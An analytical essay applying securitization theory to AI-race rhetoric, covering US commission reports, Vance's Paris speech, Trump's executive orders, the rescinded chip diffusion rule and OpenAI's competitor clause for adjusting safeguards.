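# Securitization theory and the rhetoric of the AI race

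## What is securitization theory?

A recurring argument in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a rival state is about to build a system powerful enough to settle the balance of power, so safety review at home must wait. People who make this argument may see value in testing and approval, but they contend that a nation that stops for them may lose the race, and with it the ability to decide anything for itself.

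Securitization theory is a framework in international relations for studying how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and how leaders who establish such a threat gain room to act outside normal politics. Normal politics here means making decisions by the usual procedures, with open debate and trade-offs between goals. Scholars call this process securitization, a term unrelated to the bundling of loans in finance. The theory came out of a peace research institute in Copenhagen between 1989 and 1998, and its founders are known as the Copenhagen School.

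### Widening security without emptying it

By the 1980s many writers wanted security studies to cover more than armies and wars. They argued that poverty, migration and environmental damage also ruin lives. Traditionalists kept to political and military matters and objected that a broader subject would be incoherent. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) set out to answer this objection in *Security*, which became the standard statement of securitization theory.

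One of the three, Ole Wæver, had some sympathy with the objection. His example in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) was a scheme by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who tied security to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can hurt a person in one of these respects, so almost anything becomes a potential security problem, and "security" ends up meaning whatever is politically desirable.

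Wæver's solution was to ask what form security problems share, whatever their subject. He started from war, reasoning that a state that loses one may lose the power to decide all its other questions, including pensions and schools, so the threat has to come first. For Wæver, this claim to priority is what marks a security problem, and it is more or less a historical accident that the threats have usually been military. An economic or political development could also be a security problem if it put the state's existence as a self-governing unit in doubt. The security agenda can then widen to new kinds of threat while most problems in each area stay outside it. The 1998 book applied the idea to five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

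The sectors came from Barry Buzan's earlier work and the criterion from Wæver's. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson trace the theory from a working paper Wæver wrote in 1989, through the 1995 essay, to the joint book. They add that it spread quickly, though less so in the United States, where it "never really took off".

Wæver also challenged the assumption that more security is always better. He used "security" to describe a situation with a threat and a response to it, and "insecurity" to describe one with a threat and no response. He thought the better goal was a condition in which people face no such threat and so do not discuss their lives in these terms at all, a view he summed up in the slogan "less security, more politics!" It also made him sceptical of campaigners who wanted to call environmental damage a security threat to get governments to act.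 The label implies attack and defence, puts the state in charge, and fits badly where the harm is mostly unintended. An AI race is much closer to the classic case than environmental damage is, because it involves an opponent with its own intentions.

### The parts of a claim

A securitizing move is an attempt to securitize an issue. The person or body that makes the claim is the securitizing actor. Presidents and ministers are the obvious candidates, but Baele and Thomson report that the 1998 book also names bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, so companies could qualify too.

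The actor points to a referent object, the valued thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. This is usually the state or the nation. Scholars speak of macrosecuritization when the object is something larger, up to humanity as a whole. Naming the object matters because talk of danger often leaves it vague. An introduction to the theory published by E-International Relations notes that speakers frame suicide terrorism as a "global" threat although it worries some populations far more than others, and recommends asking who is to be secured, from what, and by whom.

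The next element is an existential threat. What counts as existential depends on what is threatened. A state, for example, can cease to exist as a sovereign unit without any of its citizens dying. The threat must also be urgent. In the 1998 book, the typical plot includes a point of no return and a way out that is still open if the listeners agree to it now. Urgency makes ordinary procedure seem dangerous, because hearings and reviews use up the time that supposedly remains.

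The way out consists of extraordinary measures, which break or suspend rules that would normally bind the actor. Standard examples are secrecy, conscription and limits on basic rights. Buzan summarized the formula in remarks published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, saying that a big threat to something a group of people value highly leads to a call for extreme measures.

The last element is the audience, the people who must accept the move. The audience's role changed between the theory's two founding texts. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". By 1998 a declaration was only a proposal, and the issue became securitized if and when the audience accepted it. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a critical survey of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) call the audience one of the least developed concepts in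 the original theory and cite Wæver's admission that the term needs a better definition.

By design, this list does not include whether the threat is real. In a passage from the 1998 book that Floyd quotes in *Security and the Environment*, its three authors say they "do not try to peek behind" an act of securitization to judge how genuine the danger is. An analyst can therefore describe how a race claim works and what it permits without first settling how far ahead the rival is. But the theory by itself cannot establish whether the alarm was justified.

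### From private matter to emergency

The 1998 book places issues on a scale with three positions. An issue is non-politicized while the state leaves it alone and nobody debates it in public. It is politicized once governments have to make decisions about it and fund it in competition with other aims. It is securitized once it is accepted as a threat to survival and officials may act on it outside normal procedure. An infectious disease can move through all three positions. At first only doctors discuss it, then political parties argue over its share of the health budget, and during a severe outbreak the cabinet closes the borders by decree.

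Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics. The Copenhagen authors mostly prefer it because they think securitization narrows the space for political contest, as Baele and Thomson explain. The *Symposium introduction* to a set of papers on the political scientist Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization, however, starts from the view that extraordinary measures are at least sometimes morally permissible. That seems hard to deny for a country under invasion. So showing that a claim about the AI race is a securitizing move is not by itself an objection to it.

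### What a promise does

The theory takes its account of how words can have such consequences from the philosopher J. L. Austin. His lectures *How to Do Things with Words* dealt with utterances that perform an action instead of describing one. Wæver's examples are betting, making a promise and naming a ship.

When a woman promises her brother that she will pay him back on Friday, her words have a meaning, which Austin called the locutionary side of the utterance. In saying them, she also places herself under a new obligation, which is the illocutionary act. Her words may also have further effects, which Austin called perlocutionary. Her brother may relax or lend her more, or he may not believe her. He has a right to the money on Friday whether or not he believes her.

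Such acts can also misfire. A passer-by who breaks a bottle against a hull has not named the ship, because naming requires the right person to follow the right procedure in the right circumstances. Austin called these requirements felicity conditions.

In Wæver's account, a minister who calls a development a threat to the nation's survival moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. The minister also takes on a commitment, because a state that has declared a danger has to be seen to meet it. Baele and Thomson quote Wæver's 1989 paper, which describes the utterance as a threat "but also a kind of promise."

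Scholars still disagree about how much weight to put on the speech act and how much on its effects. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) separates a "philosophical" reading, concerned with the rights and duties that the act changes, from a "sociological" one, concerned with how speakers win over audiences in particular settings. Vuori defends the philosophical reading and insists on separating the two kinds of effect, partly because an analyst can identify the kind of act from the utterance but needs other evidence to find out how it affected the audience. This distinction is useful for studying claims about an AI race, because the transcript of a speech can show that somebody made a securitizing move but not that the move worked.

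The founders did not always maintain the distinction. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, found a single page of the 1998 book that describes securitization both as "the utterance itself" and as a process of building a shared understanding. Stritzel argues that these descriptions give the theory two separate centres. The audience has little role if the utterance itself securitizes an issue, but if the audience decides, the utterance is only an attempt to do so.

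### What helps a move succeed

Stritzel sets out the 1998 book's three "facilitating conditions". The first is that the claim has to follow the grammar of security, presenting survival as at stake, action as taking priority over everything else, and time as short. The second is the speaker's standing. A general or a head of government has authority on such matters that a backbencher lacks, and Stritzel notes the book's remark that some actors hold power as "generally accepted voices of security". The third is the nature of the threat. Tanks massing on a border are easier to present as a security threat than a slow change in trade patterns, because people already associate tanks with invasion.

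These facilitating conditions make acceptance more or less likely but do not guarantee it. An audience can still ignore a perfectly formed claim from a respected speaker. Vuori warns against confusing facilitating conditions, which belong to the politics around the act, with Austin's felicity conditions, which determine whether an act of a certain kind has taken place at all.

### The Eastern bloc and 1989

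Wæver's leading case, the communist regimes of Central and Eastern Europe, includes every element of a securitization and also a famous failure. The securitizing actors were the party leaderships. Their referent object was the socialist order, which in practice meant the survival of the system and of the elites who ran it. They thought the threat came largely from below, and regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. "Security" in the East therefore also covered economic matters and interference in domestic affairs. Western governments worried little about collapse from within, and their idea of security stayed mostly military.

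When a challenge arose, the leadership could turn a particular grievance into a matter of principle by claiming that the order itself was in danger and that the leadership had to restore it at once. This made extraordinary measures possible, from domestic repression to, as a last resort, what Wæver calls "friends with tanks".

The audience that mattered was the inner circle of the elite, whose cohesion allowed the apparatus to act. In earlier crises the party had sacrificed the old leader, a new one had called for the restoration of order, and the circle had fallen into line. The call worked because of the new leader's position, and Wæver remarks that the truth of what the leader said hardly mattered.

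Appeals to security stopped working in 1989. Years of economic failure had made the shared belief steadily harder to renew, and when the final crisis came, nobody wanted to take the central role and make the appeal. Wæver calls this a speech act failure. The regimes had now lost support within the elite. They had lacked legitimacy among their populations for a very long time, so popular discontent alone does not explain the timing. Wæver adds that for a while afterwards, politicians in both East and West found it extremely difficult to justify policies by appealing to security.

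The facilitating conditions help interpret the episode. The familiar words were still available, but no one with authority would use them. The features of the threat had also changed. West German détente policy had aimed to stabilize the existing order so that the regimes would have fewer threats to cite as excuses for emergency treatment. Wæver doubts that this strategy directly caused the events of 1989, but he thinks it softened the regimes beforehand.

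His case also shows the risk a securitizing actor takes. A speaker who declares that everything is at stake uses their general authority to block one particular challenge, and if the claim fails, the damage goes well beyond that challenge.

There are two reasons for caution about the example. First, Stritzel asks whether a model of speaker and audience suits a dictatorship, since acceptance suggests a free choice and subjects of a repressive state may simply keep quiet. Wæver's focus on the inner circle partly answers this objection, because its members could and did withhold their support. Second, the theory gives a good account of what broke down in 1989, but it did not predict the collapse. Wæver concedes that the collapse should not have surprised an analyst of speech acts, "although it did".

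### When has a move succeeded?

Scholars disagree about when securitization has succeeded. On one reading, acceptance is enough, even if no emergency measures are adopted. The 1998 book, as Balzacq and colleagues quote it, requires only that the threat "gain enough resonance" to create a platform from which someone could legitimize such measures. Balzacq and colleagues reasonably find this vague, since the book gives no way to measure resonance. They discuss a proposal, from research on trafficking in Central Asia, to treat policy change as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees and the proposal does not specify how much change is enough.

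Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, reads the Copenhagen School as holding the stricter view that securitization succeeds only when extraordinary measures are in place. Floyd raises two difficulties with this view: much security policy is not exceptional, and scholars set the criterion even though the theory is supposed to let participants decide what security is. The *Symposium introduction* also requires more than words and assent. It reserves the moral question mainly for cases that include conduct most reasonable people would find unacceptable in ordinary times, largely because of the harm or violence involved.

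The book's wording favours the looser reading. It refers to acceptance by an audience sufficient "to sanction extraordinary defensive moves", and to sanction a move is to permit it. This reading also has a practical advantage, because a test based on measures alone would count drastic steps that no audience approved as a success, and permission that a government won but never used as a failure. Measures are easier to document, since they leave a record in laws, budgets and orders, whereas acceptance has to be inferred from votes, polls and silence. It is best to use acceptance as the test of securitization and to record separately what anyone then did.

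Describing securitization as simply a success or a failure is often misleading, as climate change shows. In *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, Lentschig places the securitization of climate change somewhere between partial success and ultimate failure, using a standard that requires both an established sense of urgency and the adoption of emergency responses. Vuori also treats success as a matter of degree, citing a scale that runs from overwhelming failure through precarious, conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success. He
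 separates the success of the securitizing move from the success of the policy, since an audience can accept a claim and the state can act on it, yet the results can still be very bad.

The published cases are a poor guide to how often securitizing moves fail. Ruzicka, in *Failed securitization*, finds that the literature focuses almost unanimously on successful ones. Readers might conclude that appeals to survival usually succeed, but it may only be that researchers seldom write about those that fail.

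### Exception and routine

The theory as described so far requires a visible break, in which a speaker makes an announcement and a rule is suspended. The Paris School, a group of scholars whose best-known figures are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, thinks that much of security comes about without such a break. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* lists their work as "insecuritization theory" beside that of Wæver and Buzan.

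They focus on what Bigo calls professionals of insecurity, such as police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. These people share tools, career interests and a reputation for knowing what the real dangers are. Through their ordinary work, they come to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of a single problem, and other ways of seeing those issues, such as matters of social inequality, are no longer considered. Balzacq and colleagues describe similar research on the European Union's databases. As officials connected the systems, the field of security expanded, and some staff who had not been security professionals began to identify as such. They also cite Basaran's study of airport waiting zones, which governments often create through ordinary laws even though the zones look like exceptions to the usual legal order. If that is right, exceptional measures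 cannot be the test of whether securitization has occurred.

Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, record the general complaint that the Copenhagen theory cannot account for how new security issues take shape in the everyday practice of bureaucracies. According to Vuori, Wæver replies that a study that treats securitization purely as practice ends up mapping every interaction between people and explaining none of them. Such a study also replaces responsibility with causality, he argues, so no one in particular has to answer for the decision to treat something as an emergency.

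The answer is strong, but routine cases remain a difficulty. A safety review for AI systems can shrink without anyone suspending it. An agency may leave posts unfilled, or a purchasing office may shorten the time allowed for tests, and no minister need mention survival. Someone who looked only for dramatic announcements would miss these changes, but counting all of them as securitization would bring back the problem Wæver started from, a word that covers everything. The distinction depends on whether the officials concerned, or those who instructed them, defended the change by saying that the nation could not otherwise survive the race.

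## When does talk of an AI race claim an existential threat?

Much of what politicians and companies say about an AI race with China concerns markets, jobs or prestige, and a country can lose ground in all three without losing the power to govern itself. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump's White House on AI, later said winning the race would mean a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Both remarks appear in Transformer's May 2026 history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A lobbyist can win an argument against regulation by pointing to lost sales. According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), industry and national security figures have used the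 race to resist regulation of large US technology companies, including in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.

Warlike vocabulary does not by itself amount to claiming an existential threat. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." But politicians have also declared wars on poverty and drugs, and few people took them to mean that the country was about to fall.

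### A test in three questions

The Copenhagen School's description of a typical securitizing move gives a three-part test. A text contains such a move if the speaker names a threat to the survival of something valued, sets a deadline after which it will be too late to act, and proposes a way out that breaks rules that would normally apply. For a race claim, the threat must also come from a rival's progress in AI, and the rules to be broken must protect deliberation or safety review.

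The answers depend on how strictly one reads the questions. Losing first place in a technology counts as a threat to a state's survival only if the speaker argues that the state would then fall under another's control. "Before the window closes" counts as a deadline even without a calendar date, but "as soon as possible" does not, because people say that about most things they want. Asking Congress for money breaks no rule, however large the sum, because Congress ordinarily votes on budgets.

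A strict reading will miss some cases. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed that once a security issue is well established, nobody needs to argue for its priority. In their example, a Dutch politician who says "dikes" has already invoked security. "China" may work similarly in Washington. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people there can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Some readers may therefore supply the parts of the claim that a text failing the test leaves unstated.

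### Four texts

Four prominent American texts all fail the test, for different reasons. The first is the *Final report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, usually known as the NSCAI, a 15-member body that advised the president and Congress. The second is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The third is Vice President JD Vance's speech to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The fourth is a one-sentence statement about extinction, signed by many leading AI scientists and company heads and announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

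| Text | Threat to survival? | Deadline? | Way out that breaks rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | No, a threat to security and technological advantage | Yes | No |
| Recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | No, a threat to the balance of power | No | In part |
| Vance's speech, as transcribed by Roll Call | No | No | No |
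| Extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety | Yes | No | No |

In their opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, NSCAI leaders Eric Schmidt and Robert Work warn that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and must win its competition with China. They think the country's "prosperity, security, and welfare" are at stake. That includes military danger, but they do not write that the United States might not survive as a self-governing state. They are much clearer about urgency, writing that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025 and that America's "room for maneuver is shrinking".

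Their remedies are expensive and mostly conventional. They want a new technology council in the White House, an academy to train digital staff, perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing and $40 billion for research. They are impatient with critics, writing that this is no time for "fears of deficit spending to stand in the way of progress". But overriding an objection in debate is normal politics, and they still ask Congress to vote for the money. Their model is the interstate highway programme that President Eisenhower agreed with a Democratic Congress in 1956, and the commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* likewise calls for "bipartisan Congressional support".

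The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, proposed stronger measures. Its 12 members unanimously approved a report that lists ten key recommendations. The first is a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems at least as capable as humans across all cognitive domains. The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, and that Chinese progress may erode deterrence in the Pacific. This is a serious strategic warning, but it describes a loss of leadership rather than a threat to survival. The commissioners set no deadline, and they judge that the United States currently leads in AI models.

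For this recommendation, the answer to the third question is only partly yes. The commissioners want the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before other work. This would override ordinary commerce, though under powers that Congress granted long ago. Comparing the programme to the Manhattan Project also brings wartime secrecy to mind, but in the recommendation the commissioners ask for neither secrecy nor an exemption from safety review.

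Vance was the most dismissive of safety, but he came nowhere near claiming an existential threat. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). The only thing he said might die was an industry. Excessive regulation, he said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and promised to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). But he did not connect that danger to his case for lighter rules, which rested on growth, jobs and American leadership. A government can evidently push safety aside on economic grounds alone, and securitization theory does little to explain such a case.

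Some advocates of a harder line on China complain that the Trump administration's argument is too commercial. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan "lacks geopolitical perspective" and mentions China only twice.

The signatories of the extinction statement, by contrast, wrote that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. No threat to survival could be larger, but they set no deadline and proposed breaking no rules, and "alongside" places AI among other dangers instead of above everything else. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions". The statement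 is not a race claim in any case, because the signatories name no rival.

Some talk of an AI race does claim that national survival is at stake, but such claims are less common than the volume of race talk suggests. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, wrote in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the survival of the free world depended on the outcome of the race.

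### Threats and risks

The wording of the extinction statement, which refers to "mitigating" a "risk", better fits what Olaf Corry called riskification in a 2012 article on climate politics. A securitizing actor proposes to defeat a direct threat, often an enemy, while in riskification the speaker points to conditions that could lead to harm and proposes to manage them, by making the harm less likely or society better able to absorb it. The typical measures are precautions such as inspections, reporting duties and safety margins. They have no natural end, because such a risk can shrink without ever disappearing.

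A general who says that China will have an unbeatable AI weapon within a year unless the government at home suspends its testing rules is making a securitizing move. An official who wants every developer to check whether its models could help a novice make a pathogen is riskifying. The official has no enemy to beat and needs the testing rules to stay in force. In normal politics, by contrast, people treat safety as one good among several and bargain over how much of it to require.

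Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these patterns in 25 American "speech acts", which were government documents, statements by scientific and technical organizations and independent experts, and articles from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial reading. They then used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary".

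They found two grammars in the government texts. In the threat grammar, officials name an opponent, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. In the risk grammar, they describe diffuse dangers and propose continuing oversight. Consistent with this distinction, the code "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. Two speech acts fitted neither grammar, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI that named no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

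The sharpest contrast was between an NSCAI report and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to routine practice in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They call the risk grammar "risk-based securitization". Corry's term, "riskification", seems better because it doesn't make a reporting duty sound like an emergency measure.

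Outside government, most of the scientific and technical texts took humanity as the referent object. The authors place the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, under the risk grammar. They count the extinction statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it names extinction and, in their reading, demands urgent action beyond ordinary risk management. Applying the three questions leads to a different classification, since the statement calls for priority without setting a deadline, and its comparison with nuclear war at most hints at extraordinary measures. The disagreement is over how much an analyst may read into a single sentence.

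It is unclear which document by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) they coded. They date it to 2019 and cite the commission's interim report of that November, but they also report 696 mentions of China in the text. A library catalogue lists the *Interim report* (2019) at 96 pages, the last 27 of which contain references, so China would have to appear more than seven times per page on average. The final report has 751 pages, which makes 696 mentions quite plausible. They probably coded the final report and cited the interim one by mistake, but only a count of both texts could confirm this.

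They suggest that the choice of grammar depends on an institution's mandate, so a security commission will talk about adversaries while the White House talks about regulation. They also consider whether it depends on the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden, but they call the evidence inconclusive. If they coded the NSCAI's final report, the case for the party explanation is weaker still, because the report was published in March 2021, after Biden had taken office.

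The study also has a small corpus of 25 texts, which its authors picked by hand, so the percentages describe those texts and cannot show how common either grammar is in American politics. The authors coded the texts themselves and report no check on whether an independent coder would have applied the same labels.

A high count for a code does not amount to a claim about survival either. The study's highest reported "militarization" figure, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which supplies Congress with nonpartisan analysis. A briefing on military AI will naturally mention the military often. The study also did not measure whether any audience accepted the claims it heard, so it can identify securitizing moves at most, not securitization.

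### Disasters without a precedent

The dangers that people attach to advanced AI, like those in an older debate about computer networks, have no precedent. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, examines that older debate, in which officials and experts warned of an attack that would spread from one network to the next until power, finance, transport and defence failed together. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this hypersecuritization, in which the speaker combines many severe threats into one cascading disaster of a kind that has never happened.

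Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum took the term "hypersecuritization" from Barry Buzan, who had used it for a tendency to exaggerate threats and respond excessively. They dropped exaggeration from the definition because an analyst who calls a threat exaggerated is claiming to know how serious it really is. Cold War strategists who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but people who warned of cyber disaster had no comparable cyberattack to cite, so they used analogies such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

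Much AI rhetoric works the same way. The Center for AI Safety quoted Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb and compared AI to COVID-19. The review commission invoked the Manhattan Project. Transformer describes ideas that became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas supply the threat and the deadline that most race talk lacks. Yet no technology has given one state permanent control over the others. The US nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 until the Soviet test in 1949.

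Such claims are hard to refute because the disaster they predict has no precedent. If a sceptic points out that it has never happened, the speaker can answer that waiting for it to happen would be fatal. The lack of precedent does not make the claims false, since the atomic bomb had none in 1944. Some of the smaller dangers in the AI scenarios have become real. Dodge and Hochberg recount Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, with roughly four successful intrusions. This is good evidence for AI-assisted espionage but does very little to show that a country could suddenly and permanently lose its independence.

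### Arms race or innovation race?

In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter conclude from 34 Chinese, US and European Union strategy papers that "geopolitical innovation race" is a better description than "arms race". In an arms race, states act as single units, pursue security above all, build weapons and gain only what their rivals lose. The strategy papers seldom fit that picture. They describe networks of companies, universities and ministries, and list growth and status as goals alongside security. They mostly present AI as a technology with wide social and economic uses, and they alternate between describing the competition as zero-sum and expecting gains from cooperation. Schmid and colleagues keep the word "geopolitical" because a purely economic idea of an innovation race would leave out power and rivalry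 between states.

Their view has wide support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

The choice of words affects how easily a speaker can pass the test. Describing an arms race partly makes the claim about survival, because listeners know that a country that arms too late can be conquered. The term "innovation race" suggests less danger, since a firm or country that comes second still gains something and can often copy the winner. Schmid and colleagues warn that talk of an arms race encourages escalation and puts speed ahead of safety and ethics.

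The strategy papers they cite, however, date from 2017 to 2021, before most governments had begun to discuss AGI as something a rival might soon have. Their evidence is good for how governments described AI in those years but weaker for later claims. Using the milder label does not commit anyone to caution, either. Dodge and Hochberg, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, also deny that AI is a class of weapons and describe an industrial competition over chips, energy and talent. Yet they conclude that arms control cannot work and that the United States should go "as quickly as possible".

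## What has the race been used to set aside?

Since January 2025 the US government has dropped several AI policies, citing the need to stay ahead. It made most of these changes by the usual procedures, so they were not extraordinary measures.

### Orders and plans

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set reporting duties for developers, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order was item (ggg) on a list of revocations, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation broke no rule, because presidents may revoke their predecessors' orders at will.

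Three days later Trump signed an order about AI itself, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump named no rival and no threat to survival in the order. Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of the new policy. If a change could not be made at once, agencies were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. That provision comes closest to an emergency power, but it covered only exemptions that existing rules already allowed.

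The argument about China came after the decision to repeal Biden's order. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes a January 27 post in which David Sacks wrote that DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese model, proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. R1 cannot have been the reason for the decision. DeepSeek had released it only a week before the post, and Trump had vowed to repeal the order while still out of office, as Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* records.

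The rhetoric was stronger by July 2025. In the preface to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In a press release, the White House (2025) quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling victory in the race "non-negotiable". TIME reported that Trump said at the launch that it was now American policy "to do whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

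Taken literally, "whatever it takes" is the freedom of action that a securitizing actor asks for. The three orders that accompanied the plan were more modest, covering faster permits for AI infrastructure, exports of American models, and political bias in AI systems the government buys. Agencies were also to identify and repeal regulations that could slow AI down, including environmental ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). But the plan is not formally binding (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025), so an agency that wants to remove a regulation still has to follow the ordinary procedure.

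In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order suspended no rules and told the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientific research with AI, subject to existing law and the money Congress provides.

### A rule that nobody enforces

The government has come closest to suspending a binding rule in its treatment of chip exports. In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced models. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days before that date, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff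 to ignore it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

A year later the rule was still law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the case in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce has to go through formal rulemaking to rescind the rule, and GAO knew of no step it had taken to do so. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed, reasoning that a blanket instruction not to enforce suspends the licensing and reporting duties of every company covered, and so counts as a new rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days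 to use special procedures to strike it down. Commerce avoided that review by treating its announcement as a notice.

Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that in June 2025 one adviser to smaller companies told a government advisory committee she would still tell clients to comply with the rule as published. She pointed out that senior officials were promising more enforcement and higher penalties for export violations. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

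Officials suspended a binding rule and bypassed the legislature, but they made no claim about survival. The bureau said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". "Global AI dominance" appears only in the last sentence of the announcement.

The diffusion rule was also a control on where powerful chips and models could go, not a safety review. People who believe in the race disagree about whether such controls help. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible and to strictly control exports of chips, cloud access, software and expertise to China.

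### Competitor clauses

AI developers have written competition into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. Under the framework, if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, has the plainer wording "we may adjust our requirements".

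The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a competitor's model already helps anyone who asks to make a pathogen, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm than it would have before. OpenAI attaches several conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up.

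The requirement to stay more protective than other developers should stop two developers with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither may lower its safeguards to the other's level. But the least careful developer still sets the standard, and the others need only exceed it slightly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

A less noticed passage in the framework may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore affect the decision even when the special conditions are not met, although OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major releases.

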